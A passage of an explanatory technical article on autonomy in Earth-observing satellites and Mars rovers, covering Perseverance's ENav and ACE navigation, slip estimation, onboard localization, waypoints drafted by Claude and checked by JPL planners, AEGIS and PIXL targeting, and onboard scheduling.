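The satellite made its first flights in July 2025, including one over Brazil on 17 July, and had made eight by 29 August. On 1 August, over the Democratic Republic of Congo, it finished turning in 60 to 70 seconds. Chien and colleagues concluded that a 45-degree view, which allows 74 seconds, should be feasible. A shorter wait gives a less distorted picture and leaves the clouds less time to move. The team reported that the flights successfully demonstrated that the whole sequence fits into the time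 available, but they did not measure how many more clear images a mission would get.

JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes the July flight as the first time an Earth-observing satellite had looked ahead, analysed the picture with onboard AI and decided where to point. The claim depends on the words "onboard AI", because Japan's GOSAT-2, which measures greenhouse gases, already looked ahead to avoid clouds in routine operation. Before the CogniSAT-6 flights, the leader of the JPL project told Aerospace America that GOSAT-2 was the only satellite publicly known to do this.

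JPL planned to look for storms next, and then for fires and eruptions. A satellite could also get its warning from other satellites. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026) tests planners that combine the satellite's own forward view with data from weather satellites in high orbit.

The larger plan combines dynamic targeting with the sensorweb. In a project called Federated Autonomous Measurement (FAME), satellites from several operators are to analyse their own images and request observations from one another. JPL aimed to have its software on seven spacecraft by spring 2026 and on 20 by late 2027. *Ubotica and Open Cosmos collaborate with NASA JPL* (Byrne, 2026) gives an eventual target of more than 50. Loft Orbital, another operator, announced that demonstrations on its satellites would begin in June 2026. These announcements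 describe agreements and schedules but contain no flight results.

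## Driving across Mars without step-by-step commands

Choosing the wrong path can end a rover's mission, a more serious risk than a satellite wasting an image on the wrong scene. The Spirit rover sank into soft soil on Mars in 2009, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it, according to R&D World. Engineers still have good reason to let a rover choose its own path, because a team on Earth can plan safely only as far as the latest images show.

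Before a long drive, engineers called rover planners mark waypoints on images taken from orbit, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and outline areas that the rover must stay inside or keep out of. The rover's AutoNav software then finds a way from one waypoint to the next. On Perseverance, a program called Enhanced Navigation, or ENav, picks the path.

### One metre at a time

*Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes an ENav cycle, which begins with a pair of images from two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby rock shifts more between the two images than a distant one, so the software can calculate the distance to each point that appears in both. ENav sorts these points into a grid centred on the rover and gives each cell the average height of the points inside it.

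From this height map, ENav makes a coarser map that covers more ground and assigns each cell a cost. It fits a plane to each cell's ground and measures how steeply the plane tilts and how far the ground departs from it. If the tilt is extreme or the cell lies in a forbidden area, the cost is infinite. Ground the cameras haven't seen yet has a higher cost than known flat ground, but ENav doesn't rule it out.

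Perseverance cannot steer while it drives, so it sets its wheels and then rolls along an arc of constant curvature. In the default configuration that Abcouwer and colleagues tested, ENav considered 14 turns on the spot (including no turn), each followed by two three-metre arcs, with 11 options for each arc. That makes 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, which reach about six metres ahead. ENav ranks each path by the sum of the time it would take, the penalty for the cells it crosses, and the estimated penalty for the lowest-penalty route from its end to the goal.

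This ranking is rough, so ENav next runs a stricter safety test on the paths, starting at the top of the list. After it finds a safe path, it keeps testing until it reaches a set limit, then takes the best-scoring path that has passed. A better path may be further down the list, untested, a weakness that *MLNav* (2022) describes. The rover drives only the first metre of the chosen arc, or the first 30 degrees of a turn, before ENav adds new images to the map and plans again.

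ENav usually plans the next metre while the rover is still driving the previous one. If planning takes too long, the rover has to stop and wait, which its engineers call "overthinking". Each safety test takes 10 to 20 milliseconds on the flight processor. Testing all 1,694 paths at 25-centimetre intervals would take more than 22,000 tests and over three minutes.

In simulations on difficult ground, overthinking occurred in 20 percent of cycles. To reduce this, Abcouwer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which ground would fail the safety test, and used its predictions to sort the list of paths better. Every path still had to pass the original test, so a wrong prediction could waste time or lengthen the route, but not get an unsafe path accepted. In simulation, the network greatly reduced the number of tests.

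### When the wheels turn but the rover doesn't move

After each short movement, Perseverance works out how far it has gone by comparing images, a method called visual odometry. Counting wheel turns is not enough because wheels can spin on loose sand. The software picks out distinctive points, such as the corners of rocks, in one stereo pair of images and finds them again in the next pair. It then calculates what movement of the rover would account for the shift in all of them.

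The difference between the two measurements gives the slip. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, define it as:

S = ‖p_w − p_v‖ / d_w

Here p_w is the rover's position estimated from wheel rotation, p_v is its position estimated from the images, and d_w is the distance the wheels should have covered. If the wheels turn far enough to cover one metre but the images show that the rover moved only 0.4 metres, the slip is 0.6, or 60 percent. A rover that relied only on wheel rotation would misjudge its position by 60 centimetres after one such metre and by six metres after ten. It would then check for rocks and forbidden areas in the wrong places, and it could keep spinning its wheels until it dug itself in.

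Visual odometry needs visible features on the ground to track. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* that it has worked in 99.83 percent of attempts on Perseverance. But in late 2024 the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so bland that the software repeatedly failed to find enough points. The 34 failures there made up 42 percent of all visual odometry failures on the mission up to December 2025.

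The first two drives there ended in faults. For the third, planners switched off the usual response to visual odometry failures and required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres. The rover is designed to be able to free itself even after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress, and the ground there was firm. The failures continued for 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more features.

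### From 20 points to six wheels

NASA's rovers have used increasingly detailed descriptions of the ground:

| Rover and year of landing | What the software assesses | Effect on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Sojourner, 1997 | 20 measured points ahead | Only a sparse picture of the ground |
| Spirit and Opportunity, 2004; Curiosity, 2012 | A patch as wide as the rover, scored by its worst spot | The rover has to go around any rock it can't climb |
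| Perseverance, 2021 | The ground under each wheel and under the body, from 600,000 points per look | The rover can pass over a rock between its wheels |

*Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) explains the change between the last two rows. The older software, GESTALT, treats the rover as a single point and enlarges every obstacle by the rover's radius. As long as the point stays outside the enlarged obstacles, no part of the rover can hit anything. The method is simple, but on rocky ground the enlarged obstacles merge and leave no way through.

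Predicting exactly how a six-wheeled rover will settle on rough ground would take repeated calculations that are too slow for the flight processor. ENav's safety test, called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), calculates the worst that could happen instead. For each position along a path, it takes four steps:

1. Draw a box around each wheel that covers everywhere the wheel might touch the ground.
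2. Find the highest and lowest ground in each box.
3. Calculate the most extreme positions that these heights allow for the suspension and the body.
4. Reject the position if, in the worst case, the body tilts too far or comes too close to the ground, the suspension bends too far, or a wheel could drop too far.

Step 3 is quick because the worst cases occur when each wheel is at its highest or lowest point. With three wheels on each side, there are only eight combinations per side to check. The calculation takes the same time on any terrain.

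### A rock between the wheels

Suppose a rock 28 centimetres tall and 40 centimetres wide sits on nearly level ground. The rover's underside is normally 60 centimetres above the ground, and the older method uses a radius of 1.5 metres. These figures are invented, but the 20 centimetres of clearance required below is the real setting that Perseverance's team adopted in 2024.

The older method treats the rock as an obstacle and adds a 1.5-metre margin on each side. The rover then has to go around a strip 3.4 metres wide.

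ENav tests a path straight over the rock and finds that the ground in the wheel boxes is level to within a few centimetres. In the worst case, the body sinks by 4 centimetres and tilts enough to lower one edge by another 6. The underside is still 50 centimetres above the ground and 22 centimetres above the rock, so the path passes. The earlier setting required 25 centimetres of clearance, so ENav would have rejected the path.

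If the path shifts 60 centimetres to one side, the edge of the rock lies inside a wheel box, although the wheel would roll past it. ENav has to allow for the wheel being either on top of the rock or on the ground beside it, a height difference of nearly 30 centimetres, so it raises a false alarm and rejects the path.

Otsu and colleagues accept false alarms because nobody can repair a damaged rover on Mars. In one simulated drive, ACE allowed for a pitch of about 10 degrees when the actual pitch was around 1 degree. Too many false alarms make the rover take a winding route or find no route at all.

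They measured how this caution affected planning on randomly generated terrain, using 20 maps for each rock density. At 10 percent rock coverage, an imitation of GESTALT reached the goal in 40 percent of runs, and at 15 percent it never did. A planner using ACE succeeded in at least 95 percent of runs at both densities, but its success rate fell sharply at 20 percent coverage. A planner with perfect knowledge of how the rover would settle always found a path, so some of ACE's remaining failures came from caution rather than impassable ground.

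ACE's worst case is reliable only if the height map is accurate. When the team drove a smaller rover for 130 metres at JPL, its position stayed within the predicted limits 98.74 percent of the time. Errors in the stereo measurements caused the exceptions. Averaging the heights in each cell can also smooth away the top of a rock. Adding a 15-millimetre margin to the measured heights raised the figure to 100 percent but caused more false alarms.

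### What the 90 percent counts

Perseverance drove 91 metres on 11 October 2026, bringing its total to 45.22 kilometres and passing the 45.16 kilometres that Opportunity covered between 2004 and 2018. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) gives AutoNav much of the credit. Perseverance has used it to evaluate the terrain for more than 90 percent of its distance, compared with about 5 percent for Spirit and Opportunity.

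Evaluating the terrain is not the same as choosing the path. Verma and colleagues break down the distance up to September 2024:

- For 75 percent, AutoNav chose the path around hazards.
- For 15 percent, the software mapped the terrain, but the rover followed a path from Earth and ignored the map.
- For less than 1 percent, the rover followed a path from Earth and would have stopped at any hazard the software found.

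Together these make about 91 percent. The share for which AutoNav chose the path was still 75 percent in December 2025, according to Maimone and colleagues. Even that is far more than any earlier rover managed. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) puts Opportunity's total distance with terrain evaluation at 2.4 kilometres in 14 years.

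Earlier rovers had to stop while they processed each set of images, so driving with AutoNav was slow. Perseverance's vision processor removed most of that delay. Up to December 2025, the rover averaged 93 metres per hour when AutoNav chose the path, and 82 when it followed a path from Earth and ignored its own map. Planners took over on some of the hardest ground, so AutoNav isn't necessarily faster on the same terrain, but its speed explains why planners use it so often.

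The team's long drives between sampling sites also contributed to the record. In March 2022, the team began a campaign to reach an ancient river delta more than five kilometres away, and cut back on science to do so. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team gave priority to driving with AutoNav.

Perseverance's longest drive in one sol, on 19 June 2025, covered 411.7 metres, and AutoNav chose the path for 403 of them. The previous records were 347.7 metres, set by Perseverance in 2023, and 219 metres, set by Opportunity in 2005.

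ENav's benefits are clearer on rocky ground. In 2023, Perseverance took a 759-metre path through a boulder field named Snowdrift Peak, avoiding some hazards that were invisible from orbit. Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* quotes JPL engineer Tyler Del Sesto as saying that this took six sols of autonomous driving and that Curiosity, which has never driven there, would probably have needed 12 more.

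### Slopes, sand and glare

After AutoNav had trouble with cluttered ground in spring 2024, the team found that some of its settings were stricter than necessary. They reduced the required clearance under the rover's body. After thousands of simulated drives, they also raised the steepest tilt that AutoNav could plan for from 16 degrees to 20 in April and 24 in August. Separate fault protection still stopped the rover at 25 degrees.

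After the last change, AutoNav stopped rejecting the slopes ahead, but four of the five drives between sols 1251 and 1264 ended early because the wheels slipped too much. ENav predicts slip from the steepness of the ground, using a table engineers built from earlier drives, and makes the wheel boxes larger when it predicts more slip. But two slopes of the same steepness can be very different to drive on.

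Perseverance had its worst trouble with wheel slip while climbing the rim of Jezero Crater in autumn 2024. Planners expected an easy climb up a hill of 15 to 20 degrees that resembled ground the rover had crossed before. The soil was much looser than it looked, and drives repeatedly stopped early. The team drove the rover across the slope, sometimes backward, to reach a rockier, firmer side. For this climb, the team began choosing among several slip tables based on the slip measured nearby. The new tables let AutoNav continue at up to 80 percent slip, up from a previous limit of 60 percent.

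No table helped at a nearby site called Midtoya, where slip exceeded 94 percent, meaning the rover advanced less than 6 centimetres for each metre its wheels turned. The scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock and moved on.

Chiu and colleagues tried to predict slip from the look of the ground. They trained a model on images and measurements from 45 kilometres of Perseverance's driving. For each point in an image, it predicts a median slip, q₅₀, and a range from a low estimate, q₁₀, to a high one, q₉₀. The score is whichever is larger, the median or the width of the range:

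score = max(q₉₀ − q₁₀, q₅₀)

If the model predicts a median slip of 0.2 but a range from 0.05 to 0.65, the score is 0.6, and the planner treats the ground as risky because the prediction is uncertain. This matters because planners have kept Perseverance away from the worst sand, leaving few examples of severe slip to learn from. The team has combined the model with ENav only on a test rover on Earth, where it ran on a separate computer with a graphics processor.

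When Perseverance drives toward the Sun, glare in its navigation cameras forces it to park by mid-afternoon. For the 411.7-metre drive, planners had to allow for the tilt of the ground to keep the Sun out of the cameras' view for as long as possible. JPL describes glare as the next problem the team wants to solve.

### Finding a position on an orbital map

Visual odometry makes small errors that add up. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) says the rover's estimate of its position can be off by up to 35 metres on a long drive. To stay safe, the software enlarges the forbidden areas on its map as its uncertainty grows. Eventually the enlarged areas block every path, and the drive ends even if the ground ahead is clear.

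Until 2026, Perseverance sent a panorama to Earth, where specialists matched it with images from orbit and sent back a corrected position, which could take a day or more. With Mars Global Localization, the rover does the matching itself. It takes five stereo pairs of images that cover the full circle around it, and the software redraws them as a view from above. An algorithm then looks for the best match on a stored orbital map.

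The algorithm runs on a commercial smartphone processor that the rover carried to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. According to JPL, it takes about two minutes to find the rover's position to within about 25 centimetres, half the width of one pixel on the map. Verma and colleagues had earlier expected it to reduce the uncertainty to one or two metres. In tests with data from 264 earlier stops, the algorithm found the right position every time.

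The processor is fast, but its memory is not protected against radiation. The team noticed memory damage when repeated runs on the same data gave positions that differed by about a millimetre. Maimone and colleagues report at least 46 memory bits that could not hold their values, while JPL's article gives about 25. New software stops the algorithm from using the damaged memory. The rover also runs the algorithm more than once and accepts a position only if two answers agree, normally to within 10 centimetres.

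This check proved useful on the first full attempt, on 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre drive. The first run failed because of a memory error. The next two gave identical answers, so the rover accepted the new position. A second attempt succeeded on 16 February. Repeated runs can catch memory errors, but they would not catch an algorithm that made the same wrong match each time. The 264 test stops are therefore better evidence that the matching works.

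The rover can now drive what JPL calls "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth, though in practice its map, daylight and energy limit how far it can go. The map for the February tests covered only about a square kilometre. By October 2026, the rover's newest software could check its position against orbital maps during a drive.

### Waypoints from a language model

AutoNav can sense only the ground near the rover, so someone still has to choose the waypoints. In December 2025, JPL tried using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which can interpret images as well as text, to choose them. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports drives of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

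Engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of rover driving. Claude then analysed orbital images and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and to draw a route between them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, then critiqued and revised its own waypoints. Claude wrote the route in Rover Markup Language, which planners use to write drive commands.

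JPL ran the commands through its rover simulation, which checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's expected positions. Rover planners also reviewed the route. Ground-level images that Claude had not received gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of one narrow corridor, so they divided the route more finely there. Anthropic calls the changes minor, and Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* mentions "a few manual tweaks".

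| Task | Who or what did it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing waypoints and writing commands | Claude | Earth |
| Simulating the drive | JPL's virtual rover | Earth |
| Adjusting the route and sending it | JPL engineers | Earth |
| Choosing the path between waypoints | Rover AutoNav | Mars |

Claude did not run on the rover or control it during the drives. An animation of the second drive shows AutoNav comparing possible paths ahead of the rover, as it would on any other drive. The drives were new because a model chose the waypoints; software had already been choosing paths on Mars for years. JPL's announcement says the route was made "without the input of human route planners", but this is true only of Claude's draft.

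The drives showed that Claude could produce a route that experienced planners were willing to send after small changes, and that the rover could follow it. Two successes and no failures are very little evidence about how often such routes would fail, since the true failure rate could still be as high as 78 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The successes are also weak evidence of the quality of Claude's draft, because planners had corrected the route and AutoNav could steer the rover around rocks that the waypoints led it toward.

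The planners' correction concerned sand ripples. AutoNav's map of heights can miss hazards such as loose sand, so this kind of waypoint mistake is one of the harder ones for the rover to correct by itself. Anthropic says JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time, but it gives no measured times. A stronger test would compare Claude's routes with those of planners who had the same images, on ground that Perseverance had already crossed. The localization team used old data this way for its 264 test stops, but neither JPL nor Anthropic reports a comparable test for the waypoints.

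## Choosing what a rover should measure

A Mars rover often finishes a drive with hours of daylight left, parked among rocks that nobody on Earth has seen. Scientists can't choose a rock there to measure until the next plan. If the team has already decided to drive on, the rover may never measure anything at the site.

Wide-angle cameras can use the spare hours without a chosen target, but instruments that sample a tiny spot need one. ChemCam on Curiosity and SuperCam on Perseverance fire a laser at a rock a few metres away and identify its chemical elements from the light the vaporised material gives off. Each laser spot is a millimetre or two wide at most. Curiosity's team used to have the rover fire at a preset angle, a practice called blind targeting. Raymond Francis, who worked on the system that replaced blind targeting, says in NASA JPL's *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science*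 that the laser would just hit soil half the time.

That system, AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), finds rocks in a picture, ranks them and points an instrument at the best one.

### Dust devils and clouds

The first software to analyse pictures on board a rover predated AEGIS and looked for weather. *Autonomous Detection of Dust Devils and Clouds on Mars* (Castano, Fukunaga and colleagues, 2006) describes detectors for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, designed to make better use of memory and radio time. The dust-devil detector compared a series of pictures and marked the areas where something had moved.

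Rocks don't move, so AEGIS needed a different method from the dust-devil detector, but it reused the interface that connected the detector to the rest of the flight software, as Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues (2012) explain in *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*. JPL uploaded AEGIS to Opportunity in December 2009.

### From a picture to a target

*Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer* (Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, 2014) describes how Curiosity finds possible targets. The rover takes a picture with its navigation camera, and a program called Rockster searches the picture for closed outlines. Rockster marks sharp changes in brightness, links them into lines and cuts the lines into gently curving pieces. It then joins pieces whose ends lie close together and fills in the background, which leaves the enclosed shapes. Brightness often works better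 than depth for finding bedrock, because bedrock can lie flush with the soil around it.

AEGIS next measures features of each shape, including its size, average brightness, distance, elongation and ruggedness. Ruggedness is the perimeter squared, divided by the area, which is about 12.6 for a circle, 16 for a square and more for a jagged rock. Filters then remove shapes that are too small, too far away for the laser (beyond about seven metres) or part of the rover itself.

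The remaining candidates each get a score:

f = β₁α₁x₁ + β₂α₂x₂ + … + βₙαₙxₙ

Each x is the value of one feature. Scientists set α to 1 if they prefer high values of it and to −1 if they prefer low ones, and they choose a weight β between 0 and 1. Suppose they give size a weight of 1 and brightness a weight of 0.5. With invented values on a scale from 0 to 1, three rocks would score as follows:

| Rock | Size | Brightness | Score if they want large, bright rocks | Score if they want large, dark rocks |
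|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

AEGIS would choose rock B in the first case and rock A in the second. It aims at the centre of the largest circle that fits inside the rock's outline, which keeps the laser away from the edges. On sol 1400, Curiosity drove 13 metres with instructions to look for bright bedrock. According to NASA JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars*, ChemCam had fired at a grid of nine points on a suitable rock within 30 minutes of the navigation picture.

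The division of work between Earth and Mars is as follows:

| People set in advance | AEGIS works out on Mars |
|---|---|
| Where to point the navigation camera | Which shapes in the picture might be rocks |
| The profile: preferred features, weights and filters | Which shapes pass the filters, and how they rank |
| How many targets to measure, and with what laser pattern | Where on each target to aim |
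| A time limit | Whether there is anything worth measuring |

The original design also had an onboard planner that would set aside time and energy for a measurement only after AEGIS had found a good target. Opportunity's computer was too limited to run the planner, so people had to reserve the time and energy in advance, even though AEGIS might find nothing.

A badly aimed laser could damage the rover, and pointing SuperCam too close to the Sun can damage it. AEGIS rejects unsafe targets and cancels a measurement if the rover or its arm has moved since the target was chosen (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024, *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance*). The rover's flight software separately blocks dangerous commands. As of May 2026, no AEGIS command on Perseverance had triggered these protections, according to NASA JPL.

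### Sixteen runs on Opportunity

Estlin and colleagues list what AEGIS found in 16 runs on Opportunity, with at most ten detections reported per run. Ten of the runs had plenty of rocks in view, and 96 of the 97 detections in those runs were rocks. The other was a dark patch of soil.

Five runs used pictures of mainly soil. AEGIS correctly found nothing in two of them, but only one of its 20 detections in the other three was a rock. It also picked out wheel tracks, part of the rover's cabling and something near the horizon. The remaining run hit its time limit before producing any targets. AEGIS therefore found rocks reliably when they were present, but was much less reliable at recognising that there were none.

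### Against blind pointing on Curiosity

Curiosity's team began using AEGIS routinely in May 2016. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2017), in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory*, compared it with blind pointing over 2.5 kilometres of driving. They counted a target as correct if it was the material that scientists most wanted at that stop. JPL later published figures for the first four years:

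| Period | What counted as a hit | AEGIS | Blind pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, 2.5 km of driving | The most desired material | Over 93% | About 24% |
| Sols 1343 to 2830 | The preferred material | Over 86% | Under 20% |
| Sols 1343 to 2830 | Any bedrock or loose rock | Over 90% | Under 40% |

JPL counted 54 uses of AEGIS in the first year. With a sample of about that size, the true success rate could have been between 80 and 90 percent, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between AEGIS and blind pointing. The 24 percent for blind pointing is the rate the team expected, not one it measured by taking blind shots at the same stops. Scientists defined the desired material, so the comparison measures how well AEGIS followed its instructions, not whether the rocks it chose were interesting.

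AEGIS also corrects the aim when people have chosen the target. The rover's mast typically has a pointing error of about 2 milliradians, or 6 millimetres at three metres, which is enough to miss a narrow mineral vein. The rover takes a close-up picture of the chosen spot, AEGIS finds the vein in it, and the laser fires at the corrected position. The processing takes about 95 seconds, whereas the team on Earth would need at least one more command cycle to make the same correction.

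JPL reports that ChemCam's average rose from 255 to 311 laser shots per sol after AEGIS came into use. JPL calls this a 25 percent increase, though its figures work out to 22 percent. Other changes in how the team ran the rover may have contributed. By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance.

### Half the targets on a long drive

Perseverance has used AEGIS since May 2022, usually with a profile that favours light-coloured bedrock. The software takes 150 to 450 seconds to find targets. It can now work from a picture the rover took earlier, and it keeps its chosen targets in memory while the rover's computer sleeps, so the laser can fire later.

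AEGIS was especially useful when driving left little time for other work. Between sols 1092 and 1175, Perseverance covered 2.44 kilometres and SuperCam measured 112 rock or soil targets with its laser. AEGIS chose half of those targets, and people chose the rest. The team included AEGIS in 45 of the period's 48 plans.

Where rocks are few, small and dark, the profile can lead AEGIS to choose the pale soil between them. On one occasion, AutoNav chose a path that ended on a slope, which tilted the rover's navigation camera up toward the Sun. AEGIS found few targets in the glare and rejected them all because their distances were too uncertain. Neither system had malfunctioned, but for the rest of that drive campaign the team pointed the camera away from the west.

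Quick results can affect where the rover goes next. In one case, an AEGIS measurement showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, and the team moved on without spending time on a sample.

### Dwelling on rare minerals with PIXL

AEGIS chooses rocks by their appearance, while PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance's arm, chooses points on a single rock by their composition. PIXL usually scans a fingernail-sized area overnight, recording an X-ray spectrum for 10 seconds at each point. *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software decides whether to stay longer at a point.

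A typical scan has 2,337 points and takes about ten hours. The rover doesn't have time to record every point for longer, but it does have time for 45 extra recordings of 30 seconds each. These "long dwells" raise the total recording time at a point from 10 to 40 seconds, which doubles the signal-to-noise ratio because the ratio grows with the square root of time.

PIXL decides at each point before moving to the next. The software reduces the spectrum to 22 numbers, each representing the strength of the signal in one band, usually around the peak of one element. It then compares them with a list of rules. Most rules have this form:

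(w · ψ) / (|w| |ψ|) > β

Here ψ is the list of band strengths, w is a list of weights and β is a threshold. The dot product w · ψ multiplies each strength by its weight and adds the results. Dividing by the vector lengths of w and ψ removes the effect of overall brightness, so the rule depends on the pattern of the spectrum.

Suppose a chromium rule used only three bands instead of the 21 in the real rules, with weights of 3 for chromium, −1 for aluminium and −1 for potassium, and a threshold of zero. A point with strengths of 4, 2 and 1 gives 12 − 2 − 1 = 9, which triggers a long dwell. A point with strengths of 1, 4 and 2 gives 3 − 4 − 2 = −3, so PIXL moves on.

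Engineers derived the real weights from scans made between sols 125 and 751. Analysts on Earth had already estimated the composition of each point with software that PIXL does not carry. For chromium, the engineers labelled points with at least 2.25 percent chromium oxide as 1 and the rest as −1, then used a program to find the weights that best separated the two groups.

Lawson and colleagues tested the rules on 12 later scans, from sols 847 to 921:

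| Rule | Found | Missed | Share found | Long dwells on points below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium oxide | 126 | 2 | 98% | 19 |
| Phosphate | 54 | 4 | 93% | 22 |
| Titanium oxide | 25 | 4 | 86% | 31 |
| Carbonate | 68 | 488 | 12% | 85 |

Carbonates were difficult because PIXL cannot detect the X-rays from carbon. Analysts infer carbonate partly from differences between the instrument's two detectors, but the onboard software adds the two signals before applying its rules.

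Lawson and colleagues report that every rule had a false positive rate (the share of uninteresting points that triggered a long dwell) below 0.7 percent. Only 45 long dwells were available, so the share of them that landed on uninteresting points matters more. That share was 13 percent for chromium but about 55 percent for titanium and carbonate. A separate rule for copper did worse. Of the 21 long dwells the team examined, only four were on copper-rich points, and X-rays scattered by crystals triggered most of the others.

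PIXL also uses its limited long dwells on whichever points trigger a rule first. On sol 865, it had used them all by point 1,254 of 2,581. Simulations showed that three later points would have triggered the rule for zirconium, one of the rarer targets.

The extra dwell time changed some results. On sol 865, it lowered the estimated phosphorus oxide in the phosphate minerals from 10.4 percent to 7.9 percent. In other scans, it showed that apparent traces of zinc, yttrium and zirconium were not there. It revealed no new trace elements of interest, and most estimates stayed the same within their error. Long dwells on carbonates changed nothing because carbonate was already abundant in those scans. The benefit was modest, but using the same 22.5 minutes for ordinary recording would have enlarged a typical scan by only about 6 percent.

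### Finding what nobody asked for

AEGIS ranks rocks by how closely they match a profile, so it could choose another slab of pale bedrock over a meteorite. Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers* that explorers also want to observe things that differ from what they have seen before. Francis had helped to build AEGIS.

The current system can still find rocks with unexpected compositions, because a profile specifies only how a rock looks. Curiosity's highest chlorine reading up to 2017 came from a rock that AEGIS had chosen, and Perseverance's SuperCam first detected silica-rich material from an ancient hot-water system in another AEGIS target. Scientists can also change the profile for each run, but the system is still poorly suited to finding strange-looking rocks that nobody thought to describe.

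Wagstaff and colleagues proposed ranking rocks by novelty instead. One method builds a simplified model from earlier pictures, uses it to reconstruct each new candidate, and gives the highest score to the candidate it reconstructs worst. Another compares each candidate with its immediate surroundings. In *Novelty-Driven Onboard Target Selection in Grayscale and Color Mars Rover Images* (2021), Kerner, Wagstaff and colleagues tested several methods on pictures Curiosity had already sent to Earth. At a site with prominent mineral veins, all but one method selected the veins.

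Kerner and colleagues then tested the methods on pictures of two dark meteorites. Every method picked the meteorites in the colour picture, but none did in the grey navigation picture, because Rockster had not outlined them there and so they were never among the candidates to be ranked. They suggest that colour might help Rockster find such targets, which would also benefit the existing profiles.

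Novelty is also an imperfect guide to scientific value. In the grey pictures, some methods selected parts of the rover, though the filter AEGIS uses in flight would have removed them. When the analysis happens on Earth, people can judge whether something novel is scientifically valuable. *Integrating Novelty Detection Capabilities with MSL Mastcam Operations to Enhance Data Analysis* (2021) applies novelty detection on Earth to help Curiosity's planners review new images quickly.

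## Scheduling a rover's day on board

Curiosity usually finishes its activities well ahead of schedule. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of several Curiosity science campaigns in which submaster sequences, each covering one group of activities, finished more than 20 percent early on average. Planners set cautious durations so that an overrun will cancel a later activity in fewer than one plan in 100.

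On sol 1170, Curiosity's planners predicted that the battery would run too low, so they cancelled plans to empty a sample from the rover's mineral laboratory and cut back its weather measurements. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) gives this as an example of what happens when a team has to predict durations and temperatures on Mars.

Since 5 October 2023, Perseverance has made many of these timing decisions itself, using a scheduler called the Onboard Planner (OBP). OBP and its ground tools together are called Simple Planner. According to JPL, engineers had already proposed using CASPER, the planner then running EO-1, on Spirit and Opportunity in 2007. They also proposed AEGIS for the two rovers, and only AEGIS won approval.

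### What people supply

The team on Earth sends the rover a plan file that lists the activities it may carry out. For each activity, the team gives a predicted duration and energy use, a priority, and a window of time in which it may start. The team can also make one activity depend on another, so that, for example, the rover takes pictures of a new site only if the drive there succeeded. Some activities are mandatory, and the optional ones run only if resources remain.

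The team also sets the lowest charge the battery may reach at any time and the charge that must remain at handover, when the next plan takes over.

OBP selects which of these activities to run and schedules them, along with the rover's heating and sleep. Each activity still runs command sequences that people wrote on Earth.

### Placing activities in order of priority

OBP builds a schedule by considering one activity at a time, starting with the highest priority:

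1. It takes the window in which the activity may start.
2. It removes the times that would break a dependency.
3. It removes the times when a timeline shows a conflict, such as too much power in use at once.
4. It adds the heating that the activity needs.
5. It works out when the rover must be awake and checks the battery against the team's limits.
6. If everything fits, it places the activity. Otherwise, it leaves the activity out and goes on to the next.

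Suppose a panorama may start between 11:00 and 15:00, but only after a drive that ends at 12:30. A heater's high power draw rules out any start between 13:00 and 13:40. That leaves two intervals for the start, 12:30 to 13:00 and 13:40 to 15:00, which still need the heating and energy checks.

Unlike Remote Agent's planner and CASPER, OBP uses a greedy algorithm, meaning it never moves or deletes an activity it has already placed in the schedule it is building.

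During its first year in use, OBP took an average of six seconds per run on a 133 MHz processor that it shared with about 90 other software tasks. Remote Agent's planner had needed 50 to 90 minutes, though its computer was slower and its problem harder. OBP considers only a limited number of activities in each run. The rest wait in a reserve called the "hopper" and move up as the rover finishes earlier activities.

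### Heating, sleep and the battery

Gaines calls heating "by far the most complicated part of OBP". The rover's wheel motors, arm motors and some instruments have to reach a safe temperature before use and stay warm while they work. An activity that starts in the cold of the morning needs more heating time and energy than one that starts at midday. At some hours it is too cold for the heaters to warm a device enough, and at others the device needs no heating.

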